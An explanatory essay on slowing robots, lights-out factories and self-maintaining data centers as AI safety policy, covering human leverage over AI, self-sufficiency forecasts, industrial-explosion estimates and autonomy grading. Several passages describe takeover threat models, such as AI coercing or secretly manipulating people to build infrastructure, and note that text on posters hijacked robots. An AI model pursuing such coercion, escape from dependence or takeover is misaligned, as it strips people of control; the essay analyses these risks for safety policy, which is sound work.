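# Slowing robots, automated factories and self-running data centers as AI safety policy

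## What AI still needs people for

The largest artificial intelligence (AI) models run on many thousands of specialized chips in data centers, which are buildings full of servers with their own cooling and heavy electrical supply. People mine the raw materials, run the factories that make the chips, wire the buildings and replace the parts that fail. If all these people stopped working, the models would eventually stop too.

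Some writers on AI safety think that dependence offers protection, and propose preserving it by slowing three kinds of automation. A general-purpose robot is a mobile robot that can handle objects dexterously and be programmed for many tasks, whether or not it is humanoid. A lights-out factory is a factory, or part of one, that runs with no workers on the floor in normal operation. In a self-maintaining data center, machines rather than technicians replace parts and repair the cooling and power equipment.

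### From the mine to the server rack

Chips begin as very pure quartz, which comes from a few specialized mines. Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026), a visual atlas, traces the industry from mining through chip plants and data centers to the roughly 600 submarine cable systems that carry about 99% of intercontinental internet traffic. Globaia's companion map plots about 400 sites, including the quartz mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina.

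Refiners turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and chip factories, called fabs, etch circuits into them. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these, and it ships about 50 a year, according to the Daily Tribune (2026). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses them to produce more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a magazine debate with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee guessed that machines already do most of the routine work inside a fab. He added that fabs still need people because machines break at night, and because thousands of specialists know which settings prevent particular faults in particular machines.

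Power and construction require more people. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the supply of skilled tradespeople as one of the tests of America's AI plans. Google has warned that a shortage of electrical workers may hold back the buildout, according to The Scaffold's *The $80 Billion Dependency*. Robots have started to do some of the heavy, repetitive work. Ticong's *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (2026) reports that 72-ton machines from Built Robotics are helping to build solar power for Hyperion, Meta's largest data center project. Drones and mobile robots also inspect transmission towers and pipelines. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on such machines in critical infrastructure, recommends that people supervise them in ordinary use and take command in a large outage.

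Repair inside the data center is the best documented of these jobs. When a network link fails, software writes a ticket and a technician walks to the rack. The technician pulls out the transceiver (the small plug-in part that links a cable to the equipment), waits a few seconds and pushes it back in, which works surprisingly often. If the fault returns, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the fiber, because a speck of dirt there can make a link cut in and out. If cleaning fails, the technician replaces the transceiver, then the cable and, as a last resort, the network card or switch. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, described this routine at Microsoft, where repairs usually took days and urgent ones took hours. Their prototype robots could reseat and clean transceivers, but a person took over when the robot could not confirm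 that a part was clean. The team left laying new fiber for later. They judged that a fully self-maintaining data center, which Microsoft names as the goal, was many years away.

In September 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank also announced a server rack without cables, designed to make it easier for robots to install and swap servers, Robotics and Automation News reported. By August 2026 Meta was testing robots from three makers for swapping network cables, restarting servers and reseating hardware, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which drew on reporting by WIRED. The robots are slower than technicians, need recharging and cannot open doors on their own, according to tbreak, which drew on the same reporting. One worker thought they might take over up to 80% of some workloads, a figure Meta has not confirmed.

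None of this requires a humanoid robot. Hong and colleagues chose small modular units over one large robot because shared parts make them cheaper and easier to repair. A rule that covered only general-purpose robots would miss these modular units.

### What dependence buys

Human leverage is people's ability to stop or constrain AI systems by withholding physical work those systems need. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives an exact version of the philosophical case for valuing this leverage, with a somewhat wider definition that also counts any damage people could inflict.

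The model divides one unit of resources between people and an AI population that has goals of its own and no concern for human welfare. Let x be the share that goes to people. Let θ be the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without them, so that 0 means full dependence and 1 full independence. Let γ be the damage people could do if bargaining broke down, as a fraction of the AI's full output. With an agreement, the AI's output is proportional to 1 − x. Without one, it is proportional to θ − γ. The AI therefore does better by agreeing only if

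x < (1 − θ) + γ.

People need some minimum share of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. If that minimum is above the right-hand side, which is the ceiling on what they can get, no bargain will deliver it. Suppose they need 0.3 of the resources and could destroy 0.1 of the AI's output. At θ = 0.7 the ceiling is 0.4, so a tolerable bargain exists, but at θ = 0.9 the ceiling drops to 0.2, which is less than they need.

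A far more capable AI that still needs people for the same fraction of its output has the same reason to keep them supplied, because raw capability cancels out of the dependence term. The damage term, however, weakens as output grows, since a fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of the total. Mohseni therefore advises monitoring both what AI can do and how much of the labor, chips and power behind it still requires people.

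AI's dependence on people makes a decent bargain possible but doesn't guarantee one. If the AI's bargaining position is strong enough, people may get only enough to keep them working, which can be less than they had before. Leverage also belongs to whoever controls an input that nobody else can supply. Mohseni shows that when several identical groups could do the job, they undercut one another until none gains anything from being needed. By that logic, ASML has a lot of leverage and any one country's electricians have relatively little, though there are far more electricians. People can also depend on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization can have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off and still find it very hard to do so, because hospitals, banks or logistics have come to rely on it.

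People would lose this kind of leverage if AI became self-sufficient. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines this as AI systems having enough machines and infrastructure to maintain and copy themselves if every human disappeared. This is a demanding standard, because robots would have to keep the power plants and buildings in repair just to prevent a shutdown. To grow, the systems would also need robots to mine quartz, make wafers, operate lithography machines and build new data centers and power stations. Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for whatever ran short.

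No industry comes close to running without people. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that if all the people were removed from farming, the tractors would stand still, and that in every major sector, removing people would cut output by 100%, as it always would have. She uses "adequacy" for the point when that loss first falls below 100%, however poorly the machines perform alone. In "AI production", her term for the whole stack of chips, fabs, fab equipment and power plants, adequacy is roughly where self-sufficiency would begin.

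Under this definition, self-sufficiency depends on what people have deployed as well as on what AI could do, which matters a great deal for policy. Cotra gives the example of a world in which AI could run the power plants through robots but people have kept that work for themselves. If everyone died, the AI systems might fail to build the robots in time. But she expects AI companies, fabs and equipment makers to race to automate, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the capability exists.

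### Ten years or fifty

Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of the gap comes from different views of why today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of them. Cotra suspects that their AI holds them back more than their bodies do, as she thinks was the case with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could quickly make a large existing fleet useful. Lee points to the difficulty of matching the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Dancing looks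 harder but is comparatively easy for a robot. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so the training data does not exist. She also gave the usual reply that self-driving cars made up for weak cameras with lidar and radar, and engineers might find similar substitutes for robot hands.

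Lee puts even more weight on repair. A prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two per charge and breaks after a few days is far from a body that works for decades. Cotra asked whether a clear trend of yearly doubling, from 1,000 good robots to 2,000 to 4,000, would justify extrapolating. Lee largely agreed for manufacturing cost, but he considers reliability much harder to forecast. Ten years ago, Waymo's driving software handled 99% of situations, and nobody could tell how long the last 1% would take. Six years before the debate, Lee had also visited Starship, a maker of sidewalk delivery robots, and written that its robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but the robots are not everywhere. He would allow another 10 to 20 years to get from a first working humanoid with all the needed abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable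 ones.

AI also needs people for knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines every employee of the semiconductor industry vanishing while the machines and textbooks remain. Restarting the fabs might then take the rest of humanity decades. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on that tacit knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable. Cotra adds that more general systems could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that the payoff is so obvious, since replacing a fab's workers might save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra replies that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, so anything that speeds the building of new fabs is worth a lot. Cotra's argument about incentives seems stronger, but it doesn't settle whether the knowledge can be transferred.

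They also disagreed about a halfway stage, in which AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the physical work. Lee thinks this could be feasible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots would then need only thousands of human helpers. Lee thinks tens of millions is closer to the number needed, because the tasks robots can't do are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the job a robot can't do, that person has to be in Chile. Cotra's guess for the present day is also tens of millions.

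The number of people AI still needs matters because AI could obtain their labor without their free consent. Tens of millions of people cannot easily be bribed or coerced in secret, but a few thousand perhaps can. Cotra says that at this level, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious part of takeover scenarios. People could therefore lose their leverage well before AI becomes self-sufficient. She also considers it possible that very capable AI could bypass robots by directing laboratory work toward tiny self-replicating biological machines. Lee thinks such a technology might take decades.

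Lee and Cotra would both change their minds given evidence. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoids, because he expects specialized robots to keep needing a person beside them. Technicians still open the doors in Meta's trials, which is consistent with his view for now. Cotra would count any kind of automation as evidence, and wants someone to map the whole stack and track how many people AI could lose without harm. No one has made such a count yet, so her figure of tens of millions is a guess.

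### Leaving the dependence in place

If AI's dependence on people protects them, there is a case for not hurrying to remove it. A reader of Understanding AI made an early version of this argument in a comment on a 2023 article, in which Lee had remarked that few if any robots could fix power lines or replace failing servers. The reader suggested banning robots dexterous enough for such work, partly so that computers would keep needing people to maintain them, and argued that human-scale robots should be easier to regulate than software. In the same discussion, Lee made a related but narrower proposal to keep AI from controlling weapons and key infrastructure.

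Other readers objected to the proposed ban. One thought it unnecessary as long as all repair robots were controlled by on-site operators and not over the internet, with each operator running perhaps ten robots. The proposer answered that inspectors can check a robot's dexterity more easily than they can detect a wireless connection, but conceded that a ban would have a huge economic cost. Another reader preferred to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people want, and so keep the productivity gains. A third observed that warehouse workers already pick and pack whatever the software tells them to, so an AI that took over the software would not need robots.

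That last objection is the most damaging, because a ban on robots would not address it. Mohseni treats leverage as a way to gain time for alignment work, not as a substitute for it. If Lee is right, AI will depend on people for decades even without a law to protect that dependence. If Cotra is right, a restriction would be needed to preserve it, but would have to withstand pressure from companies with very strong reasons to automate.

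### Three motives for restricting robots

Keeping leverage over AI is only one reason to restrict robots, and people often run it together with two others.

One of these is to stop machines that are unsafe or that someone has hijacked. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research lab called Convergent Robotics, argue mainly from this side. They cite trials in which text on posters and bags overrode a robot's instructions, and they note that shutting down a fleet may mean going into many warehouses, hospitals and homes. They propose testing and research rather than a ban. Like the leverage camp, they worry that robots building robots could set off an "industrial explosion" of automated factories making more automated factories, and that people could forget how to do the work.

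The other reason to slow robots is to protect jobs. Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* reported that staff at Meta's data center in Altoona, Iowa, expect to be "gone in a few years anyway because of the robots". An article from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, describes worries about automated scheduling and surveillance at work, and urges policymakers to reward investment in AI that augments workers. The reader who wanted to ban dexterous robots cited both jobs and leverage, and called the jobs argument "good old Luddite grounds".

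A coalition can use all three arguments, but they support different rules. A reliable off switch addresses much of the hijacking problem but saves no jobs, and it increases human control only while people can reach the switch and tolerate the consequences of using it. A tax on warehouse robots might save many jobs but barely affect AI's dependence on people, because few warehouse workers keep a chip factory or a power plant running. A robot that cleans fiber connectors displaces only a handful of technicians, but it automates work that data centers cannot run without.

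## How much time a slower buildout would buy

The case for slowing robots and factories rests on a feedback loop. Today a manufacturer that wants to double production has to find more workers, which factories can't produce. If robots could do every job involved in making robots, from mining to final assembly, each generation of them could build the factories for a larger one. The result would be an industrial explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop that also includes AI, in which robots build and run chip factories, the extra chips train better AI systems, and those systems design better robots. A slowdown would only delay this process, so its value depends on how fast the process would otherwise happen.

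### From earpieces to self-copying machines

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organization published as a rough note, divides the process into three stages.

The buildout begins with the halfway arrangement that Cotra and Lee debated, in which AI directs people who wear cameras and earpieces and do the manual work. Forethought guesses that this could make individual workers about twice as productive, and that better management could make firms about three times as productive. The number of manual workers might also double as AI takes over desk jobs. Together these gains would raise physical output about tenfold. This stage needs better software but no better robots, so it could come early. It ends when people can't work any more efficiently.

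In the next stage, robot factories run without people. A network of factories makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the network can reproduce without any single robot having to copy itself. Forethought expects many early robots to be humanoid, because existing equipment suits human bodies, and later ones to take whatever shape works best.

The last stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Small things reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought infers from such cases that machines able to rebuild a modern economy might eventually double in number in days or weeks. Nobody has built such machines, and a law that counted robots might not cover them.

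Forethought expects this buildout to start later than the automation of desk work and to move more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a capable AI model once it has trained it, but making millions of humanoid robots would take years even after someone built the first perfect one. Cotra expects a similar order. In Planned Obsolescence, she argues that once AI systems can do AI research better than people, automating chip production and power plants would mainly require deploying AI widely and making enough machines for it to operate. If so, a limit on making those machines would affect the last step before AI self-sufficiency.

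### A doubling every year

Forethought estimates in two ways how quickly robot factories could double at first, using today's machines and plenty of AI to run them. One way compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers produced roughly $1 of value for every $2 of buildings and equipment. At that rate, they would need about two years to double if they made nothing but more factories. This ignores the cost of human labor, but automated factories could also run day and night. Forethought thinks skilled AI management might then cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

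The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would earn back its cost in five months. But new factories take a year or two to build, and rushing them is expensive, so Forethought raises the figure to between one and two years. It then lowers it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. Several of these adjustments are guesses. The final estimate is about a year in the main text but "a few years" in the appendix.

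In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving does a more careful calculation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder starts from the US government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. He replaces all the workers with robots and computers, assumes no other new technology, and calculates how fast the economy could grow. Its output would double roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and lacks the workers to staff extra factories.

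Binder's result is close to Forethought's, but the two are not independent. Forethought thanks him for suggesting its factory method, and both calculations use American national accounts.

The economy would also take time to reach a one-year doubling. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 2*, Binder models the transition from today's American economy, which makes plenty of consumer goods but too few machine tools. With realistic construction delays, energy output, which he uses to measure the economy's overall size, takes about four years to double and then about two more to double again. The robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth, if factories run around the clock.

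In this model, energy and raw materials limit growth more than robots do because they are harder to expand. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the long-run growth rate, so a policy that made robots somewhat more expensive would do little to slow an explosion. A limit on the number of robots could do much more, but only if it were low enough to make robots the scarcest input.

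All of this assumes that AI can already do the work. The person who posted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), to the Effective Altruism Forum made the fair point that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

### What factories have managed so far

Actual robot production has grown much more slowly. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) found an average doubling time of about three years. That figure is for yearly production, but if production grows steadily for long enough, the number of robots in existence ends up growing at about the same rate. The average covers five very different products. Production of robotic arms doubles in about eight years, wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) in three and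 a half years, drones in a little under three years, four-legged robots in ten months, and humanoids in six months.

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Denain and Rivière distrust the estimated six-month doubling time, because so few humanoids have been made and most buyers want them for research or marketing. If the trend did continue, it would lead to about 75 million humanoids in 2031.

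Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see what a sudden surge in demand might do. In the Second World War, yearly growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, and in tank production from 2.6-fold to 4.5-fold. Synthetic rubber output had not been growing at all and then rose 4.65-fold a year, but building the industry from almost nothing still took four years. In the most comparable cases, the shock multiplied yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar shock today would cut the doubling time of arms, drones and wheeled robots to 10 to 16 months, which is not far from Binder's figure.

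Shortages of factories and parts would limit humanoid production for a while. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although an American car plant can be converted in six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world currently makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, but would need unusual luck to exceed 15 million.

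Their estimates assume ordinary human managers and mostly leave out robots that build robots, so they describe the years before an industrial explosion. Binder's estimates describe an economy that has already automated everything. A slowdown would have to work somewhere between those two stages.

### The arithmetic of delay

A simple formula gives the time that robots would take to reach a given number. Let N₀ be the number at the start, N* the number at which people have lost most of their leverage, and g the factor by which the number grows each year. The time in years is

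t = ln(N*/N₀) / ln(g).

Suppose there are 100,000 capable robots at the start and the danger point is 80 million. The number then has to grow 800-fold, and the natural logarithm of 800 is about 6.7.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Years from 100,000 to 80 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2.9 |
| 4-fold | 6 months | 4.8 |
| 2-fold | 1 year | 9.6 |
| 1.26-fold | 3 years | 29 |

The start and end points are only illustrative. Nobody knows how many robots a self-sufficient AI population would need, and a simple count gives a machine that can service a lithography tool the same weight as one that can only carry boxes. But the result is not very sensitive to either point. Making the danger point ten times higher adds one year if the number of robots grows tenfold a year, and about 1.7 years if it grows fourfold.

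Fourfold growth matters because AI 2040's *Plan A*, a proposed deal between the United States, China and other countries, would cap growth in robot production at about that rate. On present trends, the cap would cause no delay. Overall robot production is growing by about 26% a year, and even humanoid production, which is doubling every six months, is only just at the limit. If robots would otherwise multiply tenfold a year, the cap would delay the danger point by about two years, from 2.9 years to 4.8. A twofold cap would delay it by nearly seven years.

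But tenfold growth is much faster than Forethought or Binder expects from current technology. They estimate that the number of robots would double each year, so a cap of fourfold growth a year would have no effect until robots became much cheaper to make. Forethought thinks this is likely, since most products get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. It expects the growth rate to double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times.

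The delay from a cap depends heavily on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. Suppose there are 100,000 robots at first, with a doubling time of one year that halves after every three doublings, which is about the rate of learning in the economy as a whole. Robots then reach 80 million in 5.3 years without a cap and 6.3 years with one. If the doubling time halves after every doubling, they get there in 2 years without the cap and 5.3 with it. If it halves only after every five, the cap never binds. The delay therefore ranges from nothing to more than three years, and is longest when growth would be most explosive. That is a good property in a safety measure, because the cap would do little to slow growth in a world that didn't need it.

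Starting late loses much of the benefit. If governments imposed the fourfold cap when there were already 10 million robots, it would delay the danger point by only about seven months, even if growth would otherwise have been tenfold.

### People in place of robots

A limit on robots would not stop AI from directing human workers. Forethought estimates that this alone could raise physical output about tenfold. Many people would do such work willingly for pay, but Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into providing the infrastructure, perhaps in secret.

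But human labor doesn't compound the way robot labor could. The tenfold gain happens once, and after that the number of people limits output. People can also stop work, report what they have seen or do the job badly on purpose. Limiting robots would also keep AI dependent on more people, which would make secret coercion harder, though not impossible.

Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of labor. A rule reserving such jobs for people would therefore do little to slow an industrial explosion. But it might preserve a good deal of leverage, because the people doing those jobs could still halt production, provided they were free to refuse and hard to replace.

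### Power before self-sufficiency

AI might also gain decisive power while it still needs people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies can put better software to work on AI research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. They also mention several things that might slow this down, including the time that experiments and supply chains take and the chance that rivals catch up, but limiting robots would not prevent a cyberattack. Cotra likewise finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep control while depending on people for key physical tasks. That dependence would still give AI a strong reason to keep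 people alive, so slowing robots protects people better against extinction than against losing control.

### What builds up behind a restriction

An overhang is unused capability that builds up during a restriction and can be deployed suddenly when the restriction ends. If governments held back robots for several years while AI kept improving, companies would have much better control software and robot designs when the restriction ended. Growth might then be far faster than it would have been at the start.

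Suppose a government freezes the number of robots at 100,000 for three years. Without the freeze, the number would have doubled every year, reaching 800,000. By the end of the three years, better technology allows tenfold growth per year, with or without the freeze. Reaching 80 million robots then takes another 2.9 years with the freeze and 2 years without it, so the three-year freeze delays reaching that number by about eleven months.

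That example assumes that robot technology improves at the same pace whether or not anyone is building robots. If the improvement comes from experience in making them, as Forethought assumes in its cost estimates, the freeze stops the improvement too and gains the full three years. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because AI can design a better robot hand on a computer, but manufacturers learn how long it lasts by making many of them and seeing them break.

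Physical limits would also slow the rebound, because factories would still take months or years to build and the supply of reducers would still have to grow. But a limit on using robots would make the rebound worse if companies could still stockpile them, because better software might then make millions of them useful almost at once. A limit on manufacturing avoids this problem.

Computing power is more dangerous to stockpile, because a data center can run new software as soon as someone installs it. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson applies this point to the AI 2040 proposal, under which the United States and China would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 but keep adding chips. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. AI 2040 estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion,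 in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore run about 25 times faster than without the deal, so a process that would have taken a year might take two weeks. In 2040 it would run about 600 times faster and might take a single day.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous things would be otherwise. Davidson accepts that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, extra speed could hardly increase the risk. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction were only 10%, the stored computing power could create a new danger.

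Plan A would make the buildout reversible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that computing power added after the deal would be destroyed if the deal broke down, for instance through kill switches that the rival controls. Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the destruction, partly because the country that broke the deal could quickly replace its data centers if its fabs and robots survived. Its rival would have to destroy the fabs and robots too, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy. Limiting robots would help here, because it would slow rebuilding and leave less to destroy. But a limit on robots alone would not stop the stockpile of chips from growing.

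Davidson leans toward the opposite approach of banning new fabs and computing capacity and letting AI advance slowly through better software. This is close to what people who want to slow the physical buildout propose. One drawback is that improved software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. It may also be safer to gain capability from very large models that reason in readable text than from smaller ones whose reasoning people can't follow. Davidson isn't sure which route is safer overall, but he would start by restricting hardware because that choice is easier to undo. A government can allow more data centers later, although they take time to build, but if it has already allowed too many, it would have to tear down some of the most valuable property in the country.

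## Defining how autonomous a robot or facility is

A cap on robots or a ban on factories without workers needs a legal definition of what it covers. ISO 8373, the vocabulary standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with a degree of autonomy that performs locomotion, manipulation or positioning. This is little help for such a law because it covers robot vacuum cleaners and welding arms as well as humanoids, and it doesn't specify the degree of autonomy. A law meant to preserve human leverage would need a level of physical autonomy, a grade for how much of a machine's or site's work, including repair, is done without people.

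### The driving levels

The best-known scale of this kind is for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard also called J3016, defines six levels based on who drives, who takes over when something goes wrong, and whether the system works only in certain conditions. Driving here means steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens on it, but not choosing the destination.

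| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Any |
| 1 | Shared | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

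At Level 2 the driver must watch the road all the time. At Level 3 the driver can look away but has to respond when the system requests it. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop even if nobody responds.

A level means little without the conditions the system is designed to operate in. SAE International's 2018 edition gives the example of airport shuttles, which have run at Level 4 on enclosed tracks for decades. A Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. Manufacturers assign the levels themselves, based on what they designed a system to do, because no set of tests could conclusively determine its level. SAE presents the scale as a shared vocabulary that imposes no requirements.

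Some lawmakers have nonetheless written the levels of driving automation into law. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires a permit to carry goods or passengers commercially in a vehicle capable of Level 4 or 5 automation with no human driver on board. Using the levels let Texas distinguish driverless taxis from cars with cruise control in a few lines, in terms that engineers already used. The weakness is that the state relies on each company's own statement that its vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails, and must approve any application that meets the rules. The permits became compulsory on May 28, 2026, and have no expiry date, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

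Companies that choose their own level can pick the one whose rules suit them. *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (Widen and Koopman, 2021) argues that the software Tesla's customers were testing on public roads qualified as Level 3 or 4. Tesla called it Level 2, so California's stricter rules did not apply. In Texas, where Tesla had a reason to claim a high level, it declared its Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, to be Level 4, while the software in its customers' cars officially remains at Level 2, according to *特斯拉获L4级自动驾驶认证，技术真的达到标准了吗？* by the Chinese motoring writer 驾驶美学 (2026). Federal regulators opened a review of about 1,000 vehicles and had found no violation by early December.

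In their joint 2022 report, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales recommended calling a car self-driving only if it is safe with nobody monitoring it, rather than tying the law to an SAE level. The manufacturer would submit the evidence, but a public authority would decide. *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust* (Widen and Koopman, 2022) proposed rethinking the role of the levels in law and instead distinguishing test vehicles from production vehicles. This proposal might make roads safer, but it would not help with leverage, since finished robots displace more people than prototypes do.

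### Stopping safely and carrying on

Even if an independent authority assigned them, the driving levels would not measure people's leverage over a vehicle, which comes from being able to withhold help it needs. A Level 5 car could go anywhere a person could drive it, but someone would still have to clean it, change its tires and repair it, and none of that counts as driving. SAE avoids the word "autonomous" partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help.

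A safe stop also counts as success under the levels. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language version of the scale, distinguishes trips on which a person may have to take over to stay safe from those on which a person may have to take over only to reach the destination. This difference is vital to a passenger but hardly matters to someone who wants to be able to stop the car, because in both cases the trip can't continue without a person.

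Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft to create team dedicated to data center automation and robotics* describes a 2023 outage at a Microsoft site in Australia, where a dip in the power supply tripped the cooling units. Too few staff were there to restart the units, so software shut down servers to prevent overheating. A protective shutdown is a proper fallback on a scale modeled on the driving levels, but this one also shows how much leverage the technicians had, since the absence of a few was enough to take servers offline.

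### Grades for data centers and humanoids

Hong and colleagues, who built the prototype repair robots at Microsoft, adapted the driving levels to data center repair. Technicians do everything by hand at Level 0 and operate automated devices at Level 1. At Level 2, robots do particular jobs under supervision or by remote control. At Level 3, they complete whole jobs with little supervision, and at Level 4, they carry out every repair unsupervised. Designers could then pack equipment more densely because they wouldn't need to leave room for people. The team's robots fall between Levels 2 and 3.

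This scale suits a leverage law better because it grades repair. But the level depends on both the machine and how people use it. The team's cleaning robot is Level 1 when a technician uses it as a tool, and can be Level 3 when a robotic arm feeds it parts. The scale also covers only work inside the building, so a Level 4 data center might still rely on people to make and deliver its spare parts. A factory version would have to grade production, repair and resupply separately, since a fully automatic production line can still depend on people for all its repair and resupply.

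China has several grading schemes for humanoids. A standard from the China Institute of Electronics grades them from L1 to L5, using 22 main indicators, according to China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025). It covers four abilities: perceiving and understanding, deciding and learning, moving and handling things, and working with people or other machines. A humanoid robot center in Shanghai had already helped produce two guides, one for grading applications and one for grading robot intelligence, according to Tongji University's *How Pudong Can Further Strengthen the Standardized Layout of Humanoid Robots* (2025). A national framework with six parts followed in February 2026. Tang (2026) reports in *China Releases Its First Humanoid Robot Standard System* that 120 institutions worked on it. The market it is meant to organize has more than 140 manufacturers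 and 330 models, according to Yang and Guo (2026) in *China introduces a standard framework for humanoid and embodied intelligence*.

A regulator could reuse some of these tests, but manufacturers would want low grades if high ones brought restrictions. They want high grades now because the Chinese system exists to help companies compare products and find uses for them. Also, none of the four abilities concerns repair or supplies.

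A law could instead set its own thresholds for what a machine can physically do, and the think tank RAND has proposed capability-based restrictions. The obvious candidates are mobility, dexterity and onboard computing. Before a robot leaves the factory, an inspector can test whether it climbs stairs, check how small a part it can pick up and examine its chips. Onboard computing is the weakest measure of the three because a robot can receive its instructions over a network. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, distinguish newer AI-driven robots from classical industrial ones by their autonomy and reasoning. Those traits are closer to what people worry about, but they depend largely on software and are harder to inspect.

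Another option is to measure how long a site runs with nobody there. This is easy to check by watching the doors, but the result depends on luck and on how many supplies the site had stocked.

### Output without people

Cotra's test in Planned Obsolescence, which asks how much output a sector would lose without people, can be written as a formula. Let Y be the sector's output today and Y₀ its output if people could no longer do any of the work. The loss is

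h = 1 − Y₀/Y.

Today h is 1 in every major sector, and a sector reaches adequacy when its h first falls below 1. If the sector is defined as everything AI needs to keep running, 1 − h is Mohseni's θ, the fraction of its productivity that AI would keep without people.

Two more milestones follow adequacy. At parity, removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people. People may still be better at many important tasks, so losing them would still reduce output. At supremacy, h becomes negative and output would rise if people left. This is already true in chess, where a human partner can only slow a computer down. The losses from removing people and from removing machines don't have to add up to 100%, because each makes the other more productive. A farm would lose its whole yield without people, and probably well over 90% of it without machines.

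Cotra also uses the measure to define the full automation of AI research as the point when the leading company could fire its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace of progress. She calls this threshold pretty arbitrary. She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year.

A law to preserve leverage would have to take effect before AI reaches adequacy in chips and power, because after that people could no longer bring output to zero. But adequacy is hard to observe. Cotra points out that nobody would hand AI research over to systems that could only just manage it, so the moment could pass unnoticed. The owner of a fab would have even less reason to hand it over to such systems.

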